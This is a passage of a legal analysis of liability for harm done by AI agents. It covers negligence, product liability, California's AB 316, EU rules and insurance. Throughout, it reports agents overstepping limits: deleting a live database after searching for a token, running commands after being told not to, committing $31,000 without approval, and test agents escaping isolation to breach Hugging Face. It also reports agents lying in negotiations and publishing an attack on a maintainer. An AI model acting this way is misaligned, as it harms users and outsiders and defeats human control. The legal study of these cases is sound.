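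A bigger obstacle is that the duty of care rarely covers purely financial loss. American courts readily allow negligence claims for physical injury and property damage, but they are reluctant when the only loss is money, because one mistake could otherwise make a person liable to an almost unlimited number of strangers. When agents that shop, write and manage files cause harm, it is mostly financial. A tourist who missed a wedding because no car was waiting would probably have no negligence claim against PocketOS for the wasted hotel bill. The rental business has a stronger position because it has a contract with PocketOS, but a court would then look closely at the contract's terms, including any cap on damages.

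### What counts as careless

A user breaches the duty of care by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. A software company that gives an agent access to its servers must take more care than a diner who uses one to book a table.

PocketOS is open to the obvious criticism that its agent could reach far more than the task required, since a job in a test environment did not need a working key to live data. PocketOS has a reasonable defence. Crane writes that nobody there knew the token could delete anything and that Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. Abdelwahab partly agrees, conceding that Railway's set-up process did not make it obvious which kind of token to choose.

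The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed. But the tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited to certain projects and environments, and apparently not to certain actions. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data. The better precaution was to keep the token somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

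PocketOS limited the agent only through written instructions. One rule told it never to run destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asked. Read literally, that rule did not cover deleting a volume at Railway, and nothing enforced it. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advisory and that real limits have to be built into the systems an agent uses. A court could use that reasoning against users, such as someone who told an agent to spend no more than $300 instead of setting the hard cap their card issuer offered.

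Vague goals create a different risk. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses an agent whose operator had told it to find bugs in open-source software, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog. In February 2026, a software maintainer named Shambaugh reported that the agent had published a "hit piece" about the maintainer after a rejected contribution. The operator had given the agent few instructions and did not review the post before publication. An employer who gave a new recruit the same brief and the password to the company blog would be taking an obvious risk.

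Earlier warnings change what a reasonable user should know. Crane lists several previous incidents to show that Cursor was at fault. In one, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. A rental business could use the same list to argue that, by April 2026, any software company should have expected an agent to destroy something eventually.

What counts as careless will also change as agents improve. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people who publish a language model's output must take reasonable steps to check it, because a reasonable person knows that these models make things up. They accept that users might one day be entitled to rely on a model that rarely makes things up. The same should apply to agents' actions, although users tend to give more reliable agents more access, so their rare mistakes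 do more harm.

Poor record-keeping seldom causes harm, so it is rarely negligent in itself, but it can cause the user to lose a lawsuit. Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest in *The Phantom Agent* that courts may draw an adverse inference against a defendant who controlled a system and cannot reconstruct what it did, meaning that the court may assume the missing evidence would have hurt the defendant's case.

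### Comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm

American judges sometimes decide whether someone was careless by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

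In an invented example, a company like PocketOS faces a 1 in 500 chance each year that its agent will wipe its customers' data, which would cost the customers $200,000. The expected harm is $200,000 ÷ 500, or $400 a year. Suppose the company could cut the chance of a wipe by 90% either by keeping powerful tokens out of the agent's reach or by having a person approve each deletion. A separate backup would instead cut the loss by 90%. Any one of these precautions would prevent $360 of expected harm a year.

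| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented, if taken alone | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep powerful tokens out of reach | $100 | $360 | Yes |
| Have a person approve each deletion | $170 | $360 | Yes |
| Keep a separate backup | $300 | $360 | Yes, narrowly |
| Have a person approve every command | $20,000 | At most $400 | No |

The company does not have to take all of the first three precautions. Once the agent cannot reach the tokens, the expected harm falls to $40 a year, and either of the other two precautions would cost more than the harm it prevented. A court would still expect a backup, because it also protects against disk failures and employees' mistakes.

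The answer depends heavily on P, the yearly chance of a wipe. If P were below about 1 in 1,800, even moving the tokens would cost more than it saved. Neither side in a lawsuit is likely to have a good estimate of P, and a small risk looks larger once the disaster has happened. The formula is more useful for comparing precautions. Whatever P is, approving every command costs 200 times as much as moving the tokens and prevents little more harm.

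L here means harm to other people. A spending cap on a shopping agent mainly protects the user's own money, so a user who leaves it off is usually being careless only with their own money. That carelessness can still reduce the user's compensation if they sue the provider.

### Causation and damage

The rental business must also show that the carelessness caused its loss. The agent could not have used the token to delete the volume if the token had not been in that file. But the loss also depended on failures by Cursor, which did not stop the agent, and Railway, which carried out the command at once. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, and Railway has since extended that delay to commands like this one. An injury can have several legal causes, and California courts can divide responsibility according to fault.

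The harm must also have been foreseeable. Hardly anyone would have predicted that an agent would respond to a login problem by searching unrelated files for a token and deleting a database. Yao describes an argument by the legal scholar Anat Lior that courts can ask whether a broader class of event was foreseeable, since AI systems can be expected to depart from their users' wishes in some way. Yao objects that this may establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but does not help to divide the blame among several parties. For PocketOS, a description between these two seems right, namely that an agent that can reach live data may destroy it. That danger is why it was careless to leave the token within reach.

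Because the data was recovered, the claim for damage is limited to a disrupted weekend, extra staff time and any customers who went elsewhere. The recovery did not make PocketOS any less careless, but it removed most of the loss that negligence law would compensate.

### Should a careful user have to pay?

If a PocketOS employee had guessed that the volume contained only test data and deleted it, PocketOS would be liable for that negligence, however well it had trained the employee, because the employee was doing assigned work. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

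Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin argue that because an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense, people might escape those rules by having software act for them. When the law requires proof of a real state of mind, it often does so to protect freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about threats to prove that the speaker had some understanding of how threatening the words were, so that people would not censor themselves out of fear. Software has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself, so Ayres and Balkin would judge it by objective standards, presuming that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or asking whether the people who built and used it behaved reasonably.

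The people who speak through agents do have that liberty. If it were easier to sue over an agent's post than over one typed by hand, they might say less. Ayres and Balkin largely avoid this problem by applying ordinary defamation law, with some adjustments, when a person decides to publish a model's output. The problem remains when the agent decides to publish, as happened to Shambaugh.

The objective standard could also mean two things for a user. A court could ask whether the agent behaved as a reasonable worker would have. The agent at PocketOS plainly did not, so PocketOS would be liable even if it had been careful, just as an employer would be for a negligent worker. Or the court could ask whether PocketOS acted reasonably in choosing, equipping and supervising the agent, which is the ordinary negligence test. Ayres and Balkin support both ideas, and would let the standard vary from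 negligence to strict liability, which requires no fault.

Gervais and Nay argue more directly for the employer model. They separate the question of whether an AI system is a legal person (they say no) from the question of whose act its conduct is, and from practical arrangements such as insurance. To decide when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, they offer five factors:

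- how much initiative the system showed
- whether it kept pursuing its goal around obstacles
- whether its designers built it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky or sensitive the setting was

Where a user gives an agent a broad mandate, Gervais and Nay treat everything the agent does to carry it out as potentially within the scope of its "employment". Conduct within that scope counts as the act of the people or companies behind the system. By that measure PocketOS would have a weak defence, because the agent was trying to finish its assigned task.

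They ran 100 negotiations between AI agents that had goals but no script, and the agents regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints. If a company's purchasing agent lied to a supplier in this way, Gervais and Nay would apply the rule that a principal is generally liable for misrepresentations human agents make within the scope of their authority. The company would be liable even though nobody there told the agent to lie. The negotiations were simulated, so they show that agents can lie without being told to, but not how often this happens in real business.

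A court would have to adapt the employer rule, because that rule applies when an employee commits a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. One way is to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been negligent in a person doing the same job. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, also caution that the five factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test.

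### The case for strict liability, and the ordinary user's reply

Some proposals go further and would impose liability even if a person in the agent's place would have done nothing wrong. The law already treats people this way if they keep a wild animal or an animal they know to be dangerous. Gervais and Nay use the comparison to show that the law can assign a risk to an owner without deciding what the animal intended.

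The invented figures above give the best argument for strict liability. After the company has moved its tokens, $40 of expected harm a year remains. Under negligence, the customers bear that cost because the company has been careful enough. If the company had to pay instead, it would have a reason to run the agent less often or to find a precaution that no court would have thought to demand. Injured people would also not have to prove what went wrong inside a system they have never seen. Gervais and Nay expect such proof to be unrealistic in many cases, and suggest compulsory insurance or pooled compensation funds. Yao cites law professor David Vladeck's earlier argument that strict liability may be the only stable rule once machines stop fitting the model of principal and human agent.

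An ordinary user has a good argument against strict liability: they did not train the model, cannot inspect it and may find out what it did only when a stranger complains. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) point out in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that how far a system behaves like an intentional actor depends on how its makers designed it, and that users have no standard way to tell. Strict liability would put the pressure on the person least able to change the design. A household also cannot spread a $200,000 loss over thousands of customers, as a company can.

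This reply is much weaker against a negligence claim, because negligence law requires only precautions that the user could have recognised and reasonably have taken. It also does little to help businesses, since the law makes employers pay for harm their employees cause even though they can't inspect their employees' minds either.

A single rule for all users seems wrong. A company that replaces an engineer with an AI agent would have been vicariously liable for the engineer's carelessness. A traveller who books through an AI agent has replaced a travel agency, and customers are not usually liable for a travel agency's carelessness. If the aim is to treat software and people alike, that is a reason to hold PocketOS liable for its agent's mistakes, but the traveller only for their own.

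### Is an agent more like an employee or a contractor?

Yao's framework relies on a related distinction in American law, between employees and independent contractors. An employer is usually liable for an employee's careless work, but a client is generally not liable for the methods of an independent contractor, such as a builder who decides how to do the job. Yao would use the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions and actions, to classify the step that caused the harm. The court would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of sub-goals and actions connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent had taken a high-risk action, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation.

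| What the log shows | Closest existing rule | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| User controlled each step | Ordinary product law | User decides what to do with the output; maker answers for defects |
| Agent chose its own means to the user's goal | Independent contractor | Generally not liable, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| User acted on the agent's advice | Professional relying on a consultant | Shares the blame for failing to check |
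| Agent pursued a new goal of its own | Employee who abandons work for a private errand | Not vicariously liable |

One case that Yao decides comes from a March 2026 report in *The New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

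Yao puts this in the contractor category, because Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the sponsorship as the means. A general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment, so responsibility may fall on the developer, or on whoever offered the agent without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make deals. The example is slightly awkward for a theory of tort, because whether he owed the fee was first a question of contract and authority.

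Gervais and Nay argue that an agent's freedom to choose its methods broadens the principal's liability, as it does for an employer who delegates more. Yao instead takes that freedom as a sign that the user did not control the work and should usually not be liable for the harm.

Under employment law, Gervais and Nay have the stronger argument for a business like PocketOS. The usual test is whether the principal has the right to control how the work is done, even if the principal never uses that right. PocketOS could give its agent rules, read its commands and stop it at any time. Unlike an AI agent, an independent contractor can also be sued and carry insurance. Yao deals with this difference by shifting liability to the companies behind the agent.

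Yao's test also rewards carelessness, because a user who spells out each step looks like an employer, while one who gives the agent a single vague goal and leaves it unsupervised looks like a contractor's client. Making users share liability when they knowingly grant an agent too much authority reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Yao does not discuss PocketOS, but the deletion would probably fall into the framework's contractor category as well. The agent deleted the volume to finish its task, exceeded its permissions and asked nobody. PocketOS might then escape vicarious liability, but it would still be responsible for leaving the token where the agent could find it.

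### What California's AB 316 changes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars civil defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It makes no exception for consumers who used the AI. In a lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion, the ban would cover PocketOS, Anthropic, and the company that makes Cursor. It would apparently not cover Railway, which only received the command.

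Without AB 316, PocketOS might have argued that the agent's decision was a superseding cause, meaning an independent event that breaks the link between someone's carelessness and an injury. Courts sometimes treat another person's unexpected act as a superseding cause, but AB 316 stops defendants from making the same argument about software.

The statute leaves other defences open and expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of another person or entity. PocketOS could argue that it took reasonable care, that no sensible company would have expected the deletion, or that Cursor and Railway were mostly to blame. It presumably could not assign any of the blame to the agent, which is not a legal person or entity.

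A user may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. This distinction is fine, and the legislature's *Concurrence* analysis blurs it further by stating that the bill seeks to foreclose the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably. A court should follow the bill's text, which protects evidence that the system's actions were unforeseeable.

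TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that would probably have failed. TechNet's objection was stronger at that stage, because the Senate had not yet added the wording that preserves other defences. Under the enacted statute, a plaintiff must still prove carelessness unless some other rule makes proof of fault unnecessary.

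### What courts have decided

When the legislature passed AB 316, the *Concurrence* analysis described the defence that an AI acted autonomously as legally untested. Companies sued over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech or the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence. The nearest ruling was the Air Canada chatbot case, where the airline failed to shift responsibility onto its software. That decision held a business liable for using AI carelessly, but the tribunal did not need vicarious liability to reach it.

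*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known American ruling on a careless user. Lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. A federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers under the rules for court filings, which apply whatever tools lawyers use. Nobody sought compensation for the lawyers' negligence, and ChatGPT had only written text, which the lawyers chose to file.

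Gervais and Nay test their approach on *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought after the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed, based on allegations about the product's design and foreseeable harm to its users. Gervais and Nay take this as evidence that courts can address an AI system's conduct without calling the system a person. But the defendants were companies behind the chatbot, the ruling came before any trial, and, as Lee and colleagues note, the court adopted no general doctrine of artificial intentionality.

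None of these rulings decides how closely an ordinary user must supervise an agent, or whether a company is vicariously liable for an agent as it would be for an employee. A lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion could have raised both questions, and Crane wrote the day after the deletion that he had contacted lawyers. But the data was recovered, so the remaining harm may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

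## When does the company behind the agent answer instead of the user, or alongside?

PocketOS chose the task that ended in the loss of its database, but not how its coding agent would react to a login problem. Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor wrote the instructions that came with every task. A car rental company suing over the business it lost that Saturday could reasonably ask why only PocketOS should pay.

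A provider's commercial deals can also influence what its agent chooses. Suppose the traveller's agent picked the $900 hotel room because its provider earns a 10% commission on bookings. The provider makes $90 on that room and would have made $30 on a $300 one. The traveller sees only a confirmation email, so they cannot tell whether the agent misread "a good hotel" or served its provider's interests.

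### Shadow principals

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, the legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) calls the companies that design, build and market agents "shadow principals", a term that therefore includes providers as well as developers. A shadow principal influences what an agent does while the agent appears to act only for its user. Lee describes this influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete.

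Lee argues that today's agency law cannot deal adequately with such companies, and that their presence undermines the law's purpose. For example, a human travel agent who secretly took a commission to steer a client towards an expensive hotel room would breach a duty of loyalty, and the client could claim the commission. Software owes no such duty, and the provider may have disclaimed it in its terms.

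A developer can change a model overnight for every user, and a provider's standing instructions apply to each new task. Employees also bring habits they learned elsewhere, but a university's influence on an accountant ends at graduation, and nobody sues it over the accountant's mistakes.

Influence alone doesn't determine how much a company should pay. The case for liability is strongest when the company profits from the error, as with the commission. Nothing suggests that Cursor or Anthropic gained from the PocketOS deletion, so a claim against them would have to be based on carelessness or a defect. Lee would adapt agency law to these companies rather than abandon it, but other scholars differ on what agency law should do.

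### What agency law is good for

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines agency law with the economic theory of delegation. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, what it must report or whether it may pass work to others. Employers face the same problems with people and respond by rewarding good results, monitoring the work and punishing misconduct.

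Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. That weakens the case for making users pay, since liability is useful partly because it gives users a reason to supervise their agents. But users who cannot follow an agent's reasoning can still limit what it does, for example by not giving it a credit card.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to apply rules for people directly to software. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask how engineers could prevent each one. Much of their answer lies in APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A shop's server can reject a request it was not built to accept, whatever the agent's goal. They also find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and propose that developers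 make loyalty part of model training.

PocketOS is an awkward case for Desai and Riedl. A better interface was possible, as they would expect, but Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, and Railway added a delay only after a customer had lost data. Their approach does suggest that when a safeguard is missing, the company to sue is the one that could have built it.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software discriminated against him on grounds including race and age. A federal court in California let claims proceed against the software company on the theory that employers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday, which made it their legal agent. The employers could still be liable. The court relied on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

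### Should whoever set the task pay?

A simpler rule would make the person who set the task liable for any resulting harm. That person wanted the benefit and usually knows what is at stake. PocketOS knew that its live database held other businesses' bookings, while Cursor may not have known this. The rule also gives an injured outsider one obvious defendant and discourages users from giving agents more access than they need.

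Gabison and Xian set out the economic argument for placing liability on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost, who is often not the user. Providers respond that they cannot predict what customers will do with an agent, so liability would expose them to a risk they cannot measure.

In the earlier invented example, moving the powerful tokens out of reach cost the user $100 a year and removed 90% of the expected harm. Suppose the provider could achieve the same reduction for all 100,000 of its customers by making its agent stop before every irreversible deletion, at a total cost of $1 million a year. That is $10 per customer a year, so the provider should act. If the danger comes from one customer's unusual set-up, that customer can probably fix it for less than the provider could.

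It is therefore sensible to let outsiders sue the user for whatever the agent does, at least when the user is a business. But that rule works poorly for deciding who should bear the loss in the end. A business that compensates its customers should be able to recover from a provider whose agent lacked an obvious safeguard.

### When is an agent a defective product?

Product liability lets an injured person claim against the companies without relying on agency law. In the United States, as Gabison and Xian explain, someone harmed by a defective product can claim against any company in the supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. American law recognises three types of defect, and each has a plausible counterpart in an AI agent.

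| Defect | What is wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departs from its maker's own design | A faulty update removes the spending limit for some customers |
| Design | Every copy carries an avoidable danger | The agent can delete live data without asking anyone |
| Warning | The instructions or warnings are inadequate | The provider does not explain that the agent may ignore a written limit |

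The design claim is the most promising one for PocketOS, though it is also the closest to negligence, because courts often ask whether a safer design was available. A plaintiff would struggle to show how Anthropic should have trained a different model, but could much more easily show that Cursor could have put a confirmation step around the model, since plenty of ordinary software requires confirmation before deleting data.

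Product liability applies only if a court accepts that the agent is a product, whereas claims over a bad service generally require proof of carelessness. Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both products and services, and think agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. Oddly, a company could then face a less strict rule as its agent did more on its own. Gabison and Xian would make up for this with vicarious liability.

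American courts have differed on whether product liability law covers software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was not tangible. The Florida court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) allowed product claims over a chatbot, but only those about the app's design, not the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that distinction. A claim over an agent that deletes files seems to concern design, but a claim over a false accusation that an agent publishes is harder to classify.

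Florida's government is testing the theory again in a lawsuit over ChatGPT filed on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the suit includes claims for both negligence and strict liability. These are so far only allegations.

Even a clear defect may bring no compensation, because American product liability law rarely covers purely financial loss. The traveller could not use that law to recover the price of a hotel room. The rental business would have to argue that the deleted bookings were its property and that deleting them counts as damage.

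### When the user's instruction contributed

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old storage" and the agent, without asking for confirmation, deletes a live database belonging to the user's client. A court could find that the instruction and the missing confirmation step both caused the harm. The provider will argue that the user caused the loss, but this should not fully excuse the provider, because people predictably give vague instructions and a reasonable design allows for them.

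If a jury in California assigned 70% of the responsibility for a $100,000 loss to the provider and 30% to the user, the client could generally collect the whole sum from either. Whichever paid could then pursue the other for its share. If the lost data had belonged to the user, the user would recover only $70,000.

The provider's position improves when a person deliberately commits a crime after using its software. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone. If an agent deletes a database on a vague instruction, its provider can't point to a person's deliberate crime between its software and the harm.

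### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the provider's servers. It treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products. An agent released in October 2026 therefore starts under the old rules, but a later update that substantially modifies it can bring it under the new ones. A directive does not by itself create claims between private parties, so if a state misses the deadline, an injured person must rely on that state's existing law, which courts should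 interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of any ability to keep learning after release. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which matters for agents because the provider usually holds the logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect, though the company can rebut that presumption. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

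A manufacturer can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. Providers may rely on this defence when an agent does something nobody predicted. They would have difficulty using it when an agent deletes something without confirmation, because the industry has known about that danger for years.

Under the directive, a company also cannot reduce what it owes an injured outsider on the grounds that a third party, such as the agent's user, contributed to the harm. But the court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault.

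Although the directive is broad, it would help few people in the examples so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. That covers a parent whose agent deletes the family photographs, but not a rental business or the traveller, whose $900 loss is purely financial.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have gone further. It would have made fault-based claims easier to bring by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules must therefore rely on each country's ordinary fault law. *When AI Agents Act,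 Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for developers.

### Terms that move the loss back to the user

Gabison and Xian suggest that users and providers could divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is liable without one. In practice, the provider writes the contract. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A traveller paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240, although the wrong hotel room cost $600 more than expected.

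The same terms required business customers to indemnify OpenAI, meaning they had to cover its costs if third parties brought claims over the customer's use of the service. Such clauses aren't always enforceable. European consumer law strikes out unfair terms, and in California a company can't exempt itself from liability for fraud or wilful injury. Courts more readily enforce a liability cap between two businesses.

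None of this binds an injured outsider. The rental business never accepted Cursor's terms, so it could sue Cursor for its full loss if it had a valid claim. The new European directive also bars companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person under its rules.

An indemnity lets the provider recover money from the user after the outsider has been paid. If a provider with a clause like OpenAI's paid $100,000 to the customer of a small business that used its agent, it could ask the business to reimburse it. The user might therefore pay for a defective agent even though the customer sued only the provider. This largely defeats the purpose of putting liability on the company that can fix the design, unless the user can't afford to reimburse the provider.

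### What insurance covers

Whether anyone can pay a claim often depends on insurance. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. A business may therefore lose coverage for its agent when it renews a policy, even with the same insurer.

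Other insurers offer policies for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than promised. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits agents against its own safety standard and links the result to insurance. These products are mainly for companies. A household's liability policy typically covers injury and damaged property, so it would offer little protection to someone whose agent caused a stranger a financial loss.

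Insurance exclusions give injured people another reason to pursue the provider, because a judgment against a small company without cover may be worth little, even if that company was mostly to blame.

### Hugging Face: a case with no outside user

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated and concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

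The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

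In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) says that nobody is quite sure who is liable when no person gave the order. But this case avoids much of the difficulty in the earlier ones, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and set the test, making it developer, provider and principal at once. It had no customer to blame and no terms of service to rely on. It is still unclear which law OpenAI broke, if any, and what its staff needed to know for liability to arise.

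Hugging Face would have the most straightforward claim, in negligence. It could argue that a company testing models for their hacking ability should foresee an attack on someone else's computers. It would then have to show that its loss was more than purely financial. The case for strict liability is also stronger here than for an ordinary booking or coding task, because OpenAI chose a dangerous activity and Hugging Face had no part in it.

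In the first prominent lawsuit, a third party, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The complaint relies on a California statute against knowingly accessing computers without permission, or causing such access (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the lawsuit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

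The hard part is proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly." *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knew they lacked permission and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth). The allegation about people is safer, because no settled rule lets a court treat an agent's "knowledge" as a company's. LASST also cites AB 316, California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, but that statute can't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

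LASST also has to explain why it may sue over an attack on someone else. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge unlawful business practices if it has lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under this law, and LASST is asking for an order that would stop OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access again.

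California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not need to show such a loss. He sued on 16 November under the same law and also alleged that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning that they interfere with rights the community shares. The state claims that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs of earlier escapes and misled the public about safety.

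The nuisance claim is less certain than the deception claim. California courts have applied nuisance law to companies that promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing. A claim about misleading safety promises fits the Unfair Competition Law more naturally and does not require a court to decide whose act the hacking was.

The penalties could be small compared with what OpenAI would lose from the state's other demands, court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, and that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, but it might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

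Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Evidence that competitors have the same problem may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but that evidence also makes the danger look more foreseeable. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a wider group of state attorneys general has demanded more openness from the company.

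European regulators are also considering the incident. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

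Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI planned an isolated test, but its agents reached a real company. Even if the Commission fined OpenAI, Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

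## What happens when the user meant harm or cannot be found?

OpenAI named its own agents as the intruders five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so nobody had to search for a defendant. But someone who uses an agent to defraud or harass a stranger has good reason to hide their identity. The law covers such conduct fairly clearly, but it offers much less to a victim who can't identify the person responsible.

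### When the user gives the order

Suppose a dealer tells an agent to assure buyers that a car has never had an accident, although it has been in a serious crash, and a buyer pays $15,000 for it. The dealer has committed fraud, just as if they had typed the lie themselves. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law. American federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it directly, so saying that software wrote the message would not help the dealer.

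Prosecutors already attribute automated fraud to the person who allegedly planned it. In 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with wire fraud. They alleged that he used AI to produce songs and automated accounts to play them, and collected more than $10 million in royalties. The charge rested on his alleged plan, so prosecutors did not have to show that the software had any intent.

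The buyer of the car is also better placed than the victim of a careless user. A fraud claim covers purely financial loss, which negligence law rarely covers, and a court can add punitive damages.

### When the user would rather not know

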